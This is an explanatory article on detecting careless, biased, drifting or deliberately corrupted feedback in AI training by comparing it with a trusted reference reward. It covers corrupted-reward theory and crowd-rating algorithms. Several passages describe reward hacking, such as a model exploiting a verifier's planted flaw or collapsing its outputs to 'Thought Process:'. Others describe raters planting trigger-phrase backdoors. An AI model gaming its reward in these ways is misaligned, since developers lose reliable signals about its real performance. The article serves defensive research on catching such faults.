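# Detecting faulty or adversarial feedback with a trusted reference reward

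## Feedback, reward and the kinds of fault

A reference reward is a trusted second signal about how well an AI system has done its work. Developers compare it with the feedback they train the system on, and when the two differ by more than chance would explain, they have reason to suspect the feedback. Feedback can be faulty because some people rate carelessly or with a bias, or because the language models that now do much of the rating change from one version to the next. Occasionally, someone deliberately corrupts the feedback to make the training go wrong.

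The method borrows from control engineering. An engineer can check a turbine's temperature sensor without a perfect thermometer by using a model of the turbine to predict the reading, then subtracting the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. The residual is never exactly zero, because the model is rough and the sensor is noisy, so engineers set a threshold and the alarm sounds only when the residual exceeds it. Working out which part has failed is a separate task. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, which is how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong, but it also lowers the power, which is how often the alarm sounds when something is wrong.

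In AI training, the source of feedback takes the place of the sensor, and the residual is the difference between a piece of feedback and the reference reward for the same item. The analogy is good but imperfect, because an engineer can use physics to predict roughly what the turbine should be doing, while no comparable theory predicts an essay's quality.

### From a preference to a score

Feedback here means any judgement that developers use to train a model, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or the result of a test. The classic way to use it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks into three steps. Developers collect feedback, fit a reward model to it, and train the AI system to score well according to the reward model.

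The people who give feedback are called raters. A rater usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing the ideal response. The two responses and the rater's choice, called the label, make a preference pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second response.

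To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95% of the time. Under this formula, even a good rater sometimes goes against the scores, mostly on close pairs, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a fault. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Preference pairs therefore provide no information about absolute quality.

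The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Then the AI system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the preference pairs. In both cases, a wrong label can affect the system's behaviour.

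The number of wrong labels is hard to estimate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic label checker over five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one and 47.8% in another. A flagged label is only suspect, so the higher figure probably includes honest differences of taste as well as mistakes.

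### Judges and verifiers

Human raters are slow and cost money, so developers automate feedback. A judge is a language model that gives feedback in place of a person. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct or meets a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides verifiers into programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, programs that run the response (code against its tests, or a proof in a proof checker), and language models that compare the response with a reference answer.

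Laboratories combine several kinds of feedback. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks whose answers can't be checked, a reward model estimates the probability that each response is better than a fixed reference response.

Automation changes the errors but doesn't remove them. A strict program may not recognise that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically equivalent rewrites of the right answer. Judges more often accept wrong answers, and attackers have got some of them to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

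### True, training and reference reward

The true reward is what the designers want from the system, and no signal measures it perfectly. Training instead maximises the training reward, which researchers often call the proxy reward. This can be a reward model's score, a judge's verdict or the share of tests passed. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the difference between the true reward and the training reward as the "proxy gap". Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to score well on the training reward in ways that do not serve that reward's purpose.

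The gap between the feedback and the true reward would reveal reward hacking, but as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) points out, the true reward is normally unavailable for individual outputs, where the hacking takes place. That paper builds a synthetic task with an exact true reward. When the true reward is unavailable, the feedback has to be compared with a reference reward, a more trusted signal on the same behaviour. The residual therefore measures the distance from the feedback to the reference, and the reference can be wrong too. When both make the same mistake for the same reason, a common-cause error, the residual is zero and the comparison does not detect the error. For example, Casper and colleagues note that people paid for knowledge work increasingly hand it to chatbots, and a rater who does so may share the blind spots of a reference that is itself a language model.

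Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, allow that there may be no true reward where only subjective and possibly inconsistent taste can decide, as in aesthetics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings express no preference at all. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two feedback datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Pure noise should mostly have cancelled out in the averages, so these raters were inconsistent in a particular direction. On questions like these, a large residual does not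 necessarily mean that anyone did a bad job.

### What can serve as a reference

Expert labels are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess model-written legal work on 30 tasks. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements, which the researchers value at about $48,500 of attorney time, or about $16 each. Much of the work was unpaid, so actual spending was lower. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts a crowd worker's label on a TikTok comment at 8.3 cents and a language model's at a tenth of a cent. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 for an example labelled by three crowd workers, and estimates between a quarter of a cent and 36 cents for a language model, depending on the model. Legal memos take longer to read than comments,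 which accounts for part of the difference.

At such prices experts can label only a small sample. To get more use from it, developers mix gold items, which have a trusted label, into ordinary work to test the raters or judges who score them. An anchor set is a fixed set of gold items that a rater or judge scores repeatedly, so that developers can see whether the scoring changes over time. In principle experts can assess anything they understand, but that covers less as the work gets harder. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

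Once written, unit tests and formal proofs take almost no compute to run and can check every output, but they suit only some domains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games. Elsewhere, programs can check only the outer form of a response. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 checkable requirements from about 5,000 instruction-following prompts, such as required phrases, paragraph counts and opening words. Judging the quality of the text requires other signals. Gupta and Joshi observe that even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

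A panel of strong judges can assess nearly everything else. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on the verdicts of a single verifier and checked the results with three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reference verdict on each criterion was the one all three shared. Each panel member scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with human graders, who agree with each other about as well. The researchers therefore treat the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". Each progress check takes three frontier-model calls for every criterion on every prompt, which they call expensive and in many settings unavailable. They also kept the panel out of training. If developers start to train on a reference, it becomes a training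 reward that the model can learn to exploit like any other.

An environment can also provide its own reward automatically with each attempt, such as the result of a game or a simulator's signal that a robot has reached its goal. When this reward is rare, people can add feedback to speed up learning, and each signal can be used to check the other. Most language model tasks have no such reward, and Metz and colleagues remark that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

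### Three bad raters and ten items

Detection depends on the pattern of a rater's errors. In this example, a reference has scored ten responses from 0 to 10, and three raters score the same ten. One rater is careless, one is harsh, and one reverses the scale, by mistake or on purpose. Residuals (rater minus reference) are in brackets.

| Item | Reference | Careless | Harsh | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
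| 1 | 8 | 10 (+2) | 6 (−2) | 2 (−6) |
| 2 | 3 | 1 (−2) | 1 (−2) | 7 (+4) |
| 3 | 6 | 2 (−4) | 4 (−2) | 4 (−2) |
| 4 | 2 | 5 (+3) | 0 (−2) | 8 (+6) |
| 5 | 7 | 9 (+2) | 5 (−2) | 3 (−4) |
| 6 | 4 | 2 (−2) | 2 (−2) | 6 (+2) |
| 7 | 5 | 9 (+4) | 3 (−2) | 5 (0) |
| 8 | 8 | 6 (−2) | 6 (−2) | 2 (−6) |
| 9 | 2 | 1 (−1) | 0 (−2) | 8 (+6) |
| 10 | 5 | 5 (0) | 3 (−2) | 5 (0) |
| Average residual | | 0 | −2 | 0 |
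| Average size, ignoring sign | | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The average residual identifies only the harsh rater. It is exactly zero for the careless and reversed raters, although the reversed rater does the most damage of the three. The average size of the residual, ignoring its sign, shows that something is wrong with all three but barely separates the careless rater from the harsh one. The slope of the residual against the reference identifies the reversed rater, whose residual falls by two points for every point the reference rises. The slope is zero for the careless and harsh raters, and would be about minus one for someone who typed random numbers without reading.

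Real data would be noisier than these numbers. With ten items, a careless rater's average residual would often be more than half a point from zero by chance.

### How each kind of fault shows

*Random error* comes from careless raters. Casper and colleagues point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to cut corners. The residuals scatter randomly around zero, and averaging over many items or raters shrinks them. Researchers model this error in the Bradley–Terry formula by multiplying the score difference by each rater's reliability, β. A rater with a large β follows the scores closely, and one with β = 0 chooses at random.

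Training tolerates a surprising number of random errors in the reward. For a verifier that answers yes or no, let J be one minus the rate at which it accepts wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. According to theory that Gupta and Joshi review, learning speed is proportional to J, so random errors slow learning, and it stops at J = 0. In one experiment they report, researchers flipped the reward on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, which the theory does not predict.

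*Steady bias* pushes feedback in a consistent direction. For human exam markers, *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* lists severity, the habit of marking lower than the work deserves, and restriction of range, the overuse of a few marks. Severity shifts every residual by the same amount. A marker who overuses the middle of the scale gives good work too little and bad work too much, so the residual falls as quality rises. Other biases depend on a feature of the response. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong, which makes the residual rise with the confidence of the prose. When the feedback is a preference between two responses, severity does no harm because it lowers both scores equally and cancels out, but a bias toward confident answers does not cancel.

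*Drift* is a change over time in how a rater or judge scores the same quality of work. The residuals may centre on zero in the first week and on minus one in the fifth, while their overall average looks small. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* addresses drift in human examiners, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session could systematically bias preference labels. Judges can also drift suddenly, and *Who Drifted* (2026) notes that a version update or prompt change can alter a judge's scoring without notice. If the residuals shift on an anchor set with frozen human labels, the change must come from the judge.

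*Deliberate reversal* makes β or J negative, and training then pushes the model away from the goal. Complete reversal is easy to spot, as the table shows, but a patient attacker would be subtler. Casper and colleagues describe a rater who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, to plant a hidden weakness in the model. If the phrase occurs in one item in a hundred and the rater is honest about the rest, agreement with the reference is still 99%, and the residuals are zero except on the items containing the phrase, which nobody may think to check. In *collusion*, several raters do this together, and their residuals coincide on the same items more often than independent errors would. Innocent raters who share a misconception or a badly worded instruction can show the same pattern, so it does not prove intent.

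*Error that the trained model seeks out* differs from all of these because it may be almost absent when training starts. Gupta and Joshi report experiments in which researchers planted faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. They also describe a case with no planted fault, in which a judge overrated phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". The residual is small on outputs from before training, then turns positive and grows as the model produces more of whatever the verifier or judge over-rewards. A check on a fixed sample of old outputs can miss this error completely,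 so the comparison has to use the model's current outputs.

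## Why detection needs a trusted source or a reliable majority

References are expensive, but a learner generally can't recognise faulty feedback from the feedback alone. Any body of feedback has a second explanation, in which the good feedback is faulty and the faulty feedback is good, and both explanations fit the data equally well. To choose between them, the learner needs information from outside the data, either a source known to be sound or a justified belief that most sources are.

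### A world and its mirror image

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a formal model. An agent, meaning any learner that acts and receives rewards, moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. It sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function C computes from the true one:

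observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

Where the reward channel works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. One example of a corrupt state is a shower in which a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits and reads 1 whatever the robot does. Another comes from a real experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race.

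The model measures performance by regret, which is the true reward that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the agent's world would have collected, minus the true reward the agent collected. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so the relevant measure is its worst regret over all the worlds it might face.

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a second one, where actions have the same effects but a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The corruption function also changes, so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. For example, a state with a true reward of 0.9 and an observed reward of 0.9 becomes a state with a true reward of 0.1 and an observed reward of 0.9. Because the agent has the same experiences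 in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both.

Let G be the true reward that the agent collects over t steps in the original world. In the mirror it collects t − G. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the original. The policy that was worst there is the best one in the mirror, where it collects t − m. The agent's two regrets are then

- original world: M − G
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

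These two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. In the world where M − m is largest, that difference is the greatest possible regret for any agent in any world, so every agent risks at least half of the greatest possible regret.

For example, suppose an agent takes 100 steps in a world where the best policy collects 90 and the worst collects 10. An agent that believes the rewards and collects 90 has no regret in this world and a regret of 80 in the mirror world. An agent that hedges and collects 50 has a regret of 40 in each, and no agent can get below 40 in both.

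Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, since observed reward has no connection to true reward if the corruption function can do anything. The robot gains nothing by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who claims to detect bad feedback must have assumed something about how feedback goes wrong, so we can ask what they assumed.

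### Suspicion is not enough

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent that corruption exists and is limited. In a second theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common.

They then compare two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it goes, and maximises expected true reward, treating observed reward only as evidence. Yet for some sets of possible worlds, both agents have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99, almost the maximum.

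The Bayesian agent eventually visits every state and settles on the one that looks best given its starting beliefs. It fails because another world allowed by the assumptions produces exactly the same observations, and in that world the chosen state is worth almost nothing while the state that looked worst is worth 1. This can happen with only two corrupt states. Revisiting a state doesn't help because the observed reward is the same each time, so the agent can't get the evidence it needs to tell the two worlds apart, however carefully it reasons. This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose starting beliefs happen to be right can do well.

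An agent can partly protect itself without any new information by picking at random among the many states with high observed rewards, instead of going to the state with the highest. If few states are corrupt, it will probably avoid them. Under the same easy conditions, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06, but the agent still doesn't know which states are corrupt.

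### Seeing a reward from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the feedback channel is faulty there, every reading of that state's reward comes through the faulty channel. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen can ask a person how much reward it should get for being in the shower.

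Their smallest example has two states, with rewards of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows that at most one state is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means the first state is worth 0 and the second 1. A question mark means the agent can't see that reward from its current state.

| Kind of feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
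| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both views give the rewards as (0, 1). These must be the true rewards, because the agent knows that the two states are not both corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the agent has only one reading of each reward. The true rewards may be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

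The general condition is short. When at most q observers are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it has

- one observer of that state that it knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q observers of that state.

The agent believes the safe observer. In the other case, it can take a majority vote, because at most q observers are wrong and at least q + 1 are right. The observers that are right all give the same answer, so that answer wins. With exactly 2q observers, the vote can tie. If the condition holds for every state, the agent learns all the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret then falls to zero.

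"Observer" here means a state from which the agent observes, but the same count applies to human raters. If up to two raters may be lying and the others never make mistakes, five is the smallest number of ratings per item that is enough.

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one observer per state, so it meets the condition only if nothing is corrupt. An agent that infers values by watching a person act learns mostly about states close to its own, so each state may have too few observers. Stories do better because the agent can receive a story about any situation almost anywhere. Occasional careful human evaluation also does better if the agent receives it in a laboratory where the channel is known to work, and this evaluation is a reference reward. Without a safe observer or a limit on corruption, decoupling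 does not rule out the mirror world, because all the observers might be corrupt in the same consistent way.

### The same symmetry in verifiers and raters

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make a similar argument about models trained on a verifier's verdicts. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct response but may accept a wrong one. Whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong, it gives the same rewards, so training runs the same way and leaves the same kind of record, even if developers log every prompt, response, gradient and parameter. A monitor that reads only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its power equals its false alarm rate and it is useless as a test.

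It is possible to know that some responses are wrong without knowing which ones. No training adjustment that relies on the record alone, including the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without putting correct responses at risk.

The proof allows any set of accepted responses to be the correct ones, but developers normally know more than that. Anyone who read the outputs of the model that learned to write little besides "Thought Process:" would have seen the problem at once. But they would be judging the outputs by their own idea of an answer, which is itself an outside source. Moya and colleagues deliberately add an outside source, using audits that reveal whether some of the accepted responses are correct. In their language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on the audits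 reversed the trend.

For raters, the symmetry is visible in the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability β for each rater k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

Reversing the sign of every score r and every β leaves their product unchanged. A rater with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time when A leads by two points, and so does a rater with β = −1 when A trails by two points. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether the raters are honest people judging by the true scores or saboteurs judging by the opposite ones.

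*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that preference data determine all the scores and reliabilities except for a constant added to the scores, a change of scale and the sign they all share. This holds when the comparisons link all the items and the raters are linked through pairs they share. Only the sign affects which response is better, because flipping it reverses every ranking. The paper's algorithm begins by trusting all raters equally, so it takes the sign from the majority, whether or not the majority is honest.

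One rater known to be right more than half the time can also settle the sign. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011), Ghosh, Kale and McAfee study thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on website comments, where each rater is right with a fixed but unknown probability. They point out that nobody can do better than guess without knowing something about the raters. Their method finds the main pattern of agreement in the votes, which sorts the comments into two groups but doesn't show which group is abusive. The site then uses the trusted rater's votes to decide, without needing to know exactly how accurate that rater is.

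In their analysis, a rater's informativeness is (2ψ − 1)², where ψ is the probability that the rater is right. This is 0.64 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and also for one who is wrong 90% of the time. Once we know the sign, meaning whether a rater is usually right or usually wrong, the two are equally useful because we can reverse the second rater's votes. A trusted rater can settle the sign without being very accurate. If the trusted rater is right 60% of the time and makes independent errors, and the groups are otherwise correct, 100 votes give the right sign about 97% of the time.

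### An honest minority and a manager

A majority can be wrong even when no one is malicious. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, and adding raters on a question like this only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can be learned when most of the data may be bad. In its semi-verified learning setting, the learner has a small number of verified points and a large dataset in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine. The rest can be arbitrary, or even chosen by an adversary. If half of the large dataset is genuine, the other half might be an exact copy shifted to one side, and the learner could not tell from the large dataset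 alone which half is genuine.

Often, though, the learner can narrow the truth down to a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to correct. This is possible because bad data that resemble the good data do little harm, while bad data that differ sharply form a separate cluster. The learner then uses the verified points to choose among the candidates. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points that grows only with log m, so going from 4 candidates to 16 doubles the number needed. However, the chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms for estimating averages produced only rough lists, so their final answers were rough too.

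*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the same idea to raters. It describes a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Many people rate the items, but only an unknown minority of the raters are honest. The manager can also rate a few items personally.

Suppose ten raters each choose the best three of six essays. Four honest raters choose A, B and C, but the other six collude to choose D, E and F and would win any vote. A manager who reads A and E and finds A much better has enough evidence to trust the smaller group. The manager has little to check because the honest raters agree with each other, and only a few separate groups can be as large as theirs. If honest raters make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α such groups, which means two when four of the ten raters are honest.

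Forming the groups is harder in practice, because two raters seldom judge the same items. If each person rates 20 items out of 10,000, only about one pair of raters in 25 has any item in common. The algorithm therefore works on all the ratings together:

1. It sets up a grid with a row for each rater and a column for each item, which should hold a 1 wherever the item is among that rater's favourites. Most of the grid is unknown.
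2. It fills in the grid to match the ratings received, while keeping the grid simple enough for a few underlying patterns to generate. Honest raters have the same favourites, so their rows should come out nearly alike.
3. It limits every row to the same number of favourites. Otherwise a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would outweigh honest raters who praise one item in ten.
4. The manager rates some items chosen at random, and the algorithm scores each row by how well its favourites did.
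5. It averages the best-scoring rows, as many as there are thought to be honest raters, and turns the average into a final selection.

The manager's ratings are necessary when honest raters may be a minority, because an adversary could create a group of fake raters by copying the honest group's ratings and shuffling which items they apply to. The fake raters would agree with each other exactly as much as the honest ones do.

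The manager also rates last, after everyone else has finished, because the theorem allows for dishonest raters who collude and react to every rating made so far. If the manager went first and the ratings leaked, dishonest raters could agree with the manager on those items and lie about everything else. Gold items have the same weakness, since a rater who recognises them can rate only those honestly. Steinhardt and colleagues add that gold items work better for tasks with one right answer than for tasks like translating a paragraph or drawing a picture, whereas a manager can judge any answer after seeing it.

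### How many ratings

Let f be the share of items the manager wants to select (the best tenth, say), and let ε be the acceptable shortfall in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of raters and items, the method succeeds with 99% probability if

- each rater rates at least a constant times 1 / (f α³ ε⁴) items
- the manager rates at least a constant times log(1 / (α f ε)) / (f ε²) items

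The number of raters appears in neither formula, so doubling it adds no work for any one rater or for the manager. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, but we can set them to 1 for an example. If a fifth of the raters are honest, the manager wants the best fifth of the items, and ε is 0.1, then the manager has to rate about 2,800 items, which is a lot of work but possible. Each rater would have to rate about six million items, far more than a person could.

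The figure for raters is an upper limit from a proof, and Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that it is the best possible. They hope for a formula that would give about 800 in this example. There is less room to reduce the manager's share, because when the honest fraction is no larger than f, any method needs at least roughly 1/(f ε²) ratings from the manager, or 500 here, again ignoring constants. The theorem shows that an honest minority can be enough, but its figures are not practical staffing estimates.

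Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, push the honest fraction much lower. In their model every item is true or false, and each evaluator judges r items picked at random. Honest evaluators err independently with probability p. Nearly all the true values are recoverable if the honest fraction exceeds

1 / (2 − 2p)^r

With ten items each and no mistakes, that is 1/1024. One honest evaluator in a thousand is enough.

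The threshold comes from counting answer patterns. Ten true-or-false answers can form 1,024 patterns. If the share of honest evaluators is at or below the threshold, dishonest evaluators can arrange their answers so that all the patterns are equally common for every set of ten items, and the data then contain no information. Above the threshold, the honest evaluators make the correct pattern more common than 1 in 1,024, so some other pattern must be less common than that, and the learner can rule it out.

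When each exclusion covers two items, the algorithm uses these exclusions to infer answers. If "A true, B false" is impossible, then A being true implies that B is true. Each item has one value, which Meister and Valiant call optimistic, that would settle at least half of the other items in this way. The algorithm assumes that every item has the opposite, pessimistic value and checks a random sample against trusted answers. If the whole sample agrees, the assumption is right for nearly all items. If any item disagrees, that item has its optimistic value, which settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats on the remaining items.

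The algorithm needs more than n^r evaluators, where n is the number of items and r is the number each evaluator judges. For 100 items and ten judgements each, that is 10^20 evaluators. Two judgements each reduces it to 10,000, but then more than a quarter of the evaluators must be honest. Honest evaluators' mistakes also raise the required honest fraction quickly. With ten judgements each, it rises from 1/1024 to about 1/357 if honest evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and to 1/110 if they are wrong 20% of the time. The number of trusted answers needed doesn't grow with n, but for the fast version of the algorithm it grows with 4^r, which is about a million when r is ten.

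Zeng and Shen keep the number of trusted answers constant with a more ordinary crowd by asking for them only where the crowd is divided. If 80% of workers may be dishonest and honest workers err 1% of the time, a wrong answer can get at most 80.2% of the votes, from all the dishonest workers plus the honest ones who err. Any larger majority must be right, so the learner can accept its answer. When the majority is smaller, the learner asks the trusted source and drops the workers who got that item wrong. Dishonest workers do no harm when they answer correctly, and many are caught when they lie. The Philadelphia question, with its majority of a little over 60%, would go to the trusted source. But the honest workers' error rate on every item must stay below a sixteenth of the fraction of workers who are honest, which is 1.25% when a fifth are honest.

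### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of these results need honest raters to make *independent* errors, though their standards may differ. Steinhardt and colleagues allow some honest raters to be harsher than others, as long as they rank items roughly as the manager would. The guarantee loosens when agreement is weak, so if honest raters match the manager's yes-or-no verdict only three times in five, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises from 2ε to 6ε. Shared mistakes are more damaging, because averaging doesn't remove them.

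Language models used as judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. A panel of nine independent judges can outvote four corrupt members, but a panel of two can't outvote even one. The comparison is rough, since the effective number of votes describes average correlation and not the worst case, but it suggests that the number of judges overstates the protection they give.

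Errors can also cluster by prompt. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, perhaps partly because some prompts are harder than others. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight such responses give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A manager with a fixed budget therefore learns more about a checker by testing it on new prompts than on more responses to an old one.

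The user also has to supply the *limit on corruption*, which is q in Everitt's condition and α in the manager's algorithm, and the feedback can't confirm it. Where accounts are free, one attacker can open a hundred, and Ghosh and colleagues say their algorithms tolerate only a small constant fraction of fake identities. Everitt and colleagues defend their limit mainly for faulty sensors, where most places are plausibly unaffected, and suggest that irrational or mistaken supervisors need other assumptions.

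Training can also push the error rate past a limit that held at the start. Moya and colleagues show that rewarding wrong responses that were accepted can raise their share of all accepted responses, which strengthens the pressure to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A value of q based on the weak model's responses would be far too low for the stronger model.

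Finally, the *manager has to be right on average*. The manager's ratings of an item can be noisy, but they must average out to its true quality. Published reference labels often don't meet this standard. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on steps in mathematical reasoning. A manager can make up for random errors by rating more items, but if the errors follow a pattern that one group of raters shares, the algorithm will prefer that group. For example, a manager who overrates confident prose will pick raters who also overrate it.

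Even with a perfect manager, the guarantee covers only averages. If the trigger phrase occurs in 1% of items, the attack fits well within an allowed shortfall of 0.1, and the attackers' rows in the grid will score almost as well as the honest ones. About 28 of the manager's 2,800 ratings would be for items with the phrase, which is probably enough to expose the attackers if someone examines those items separately.

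## Testing the gap between feedback and reference

A developer who has a reference can check feedback in six steps:

1. Choose the items, either gold items prepared in advance or a random sample of finished work.
2. Get a reference label for each item from someone who hasn't seen the feedback.
3. Subtract the reference from the feedback to get the residuals.
4. Summarise the residuals in a few numbers.
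5. Compare each number with a threshold.
6. Act on any alarm, for example by retesting the rater, adjusting the scores, rewriting the instructions or discarding the feedback.

The condition in step 2 matters because an expert who sees a rater's label may shift their own judgment toward it, which would make the residuals too small. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a study of firearms examiners, who judge whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. The threshold in step 5 should also be fixed before anyone sees the results, because afterward it is easy to pick one that flags a particular rater.

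### Summarising the residuals

The careless, harsh and reversed raters from the ten-item example are easy to tell apart with three numbers each.

| Rater | Mean residual | Spread of residuals | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| Harsh | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed | 0 | 4.5 | −1 |

The mean residual measures harshness or leniency. The spread, here the standard deviation, increases when the rater is careless. The correlation shows how much information the scores carry about quality, whatever scale the rater uses. The harsh rater's scores have lost no information, so adding two points to each corrects them. If a rater typed random numbers, the correlation would be near zero and no adjustment would correct the scores.

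These numbers cover the whole test, so they can hide a weakness on one topic. Suppose a rater judges 100 gold items, 20 of them about law, and gets 78 of the other 80 right but only 10 of the legal ones. The overall accuracy is 88%, although on law the rater does no better than a coin flip. Splitting the results by topic reveals the fault, since a rater with a true accuracy of 90% would get 10 or fewer of 20 items right only about once in 140,000 tests. But each topic has fewer items than the whole test, and a developer who checks enough topics will find one that looks bad by chance.

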